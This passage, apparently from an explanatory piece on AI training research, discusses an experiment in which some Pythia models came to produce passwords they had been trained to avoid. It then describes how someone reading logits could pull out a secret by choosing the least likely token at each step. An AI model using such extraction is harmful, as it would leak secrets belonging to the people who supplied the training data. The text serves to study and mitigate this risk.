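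The effect also faded as training went on, and it appeared only in some Pythia models. It required the two different prefixes, a held-out share below 25%, and freezing half of the network during the second phase so that the memorised passwords stayed usable in other contexts. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, a post about the same experiment, Roger calls the set-up a "worst-case toy setting" and suggests that larger networks might not need the freezing.

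A more direct leak doesn't depend on any of this. After the second phase, the bad passwords are far less likely than random ones. Roger points out that someone who can read the model's logits could look for tokens with abnormally low scores. Choosing the least likely password token at each step might then reveal a secret that the model would never write by itself.

The form of the penalty should affect how much the model memorises. A password token the model can only guess has a probability of 1/26, so the downward push on its logit would be 0.96 under gradient ascent and 0.04 under unlikelihood. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a penalty that fades for unlikely text. If a bad example contains a secret, developers can replace the secret with a made-up string before training, so that the model can still learn not to reveal passwords without learning the real one.
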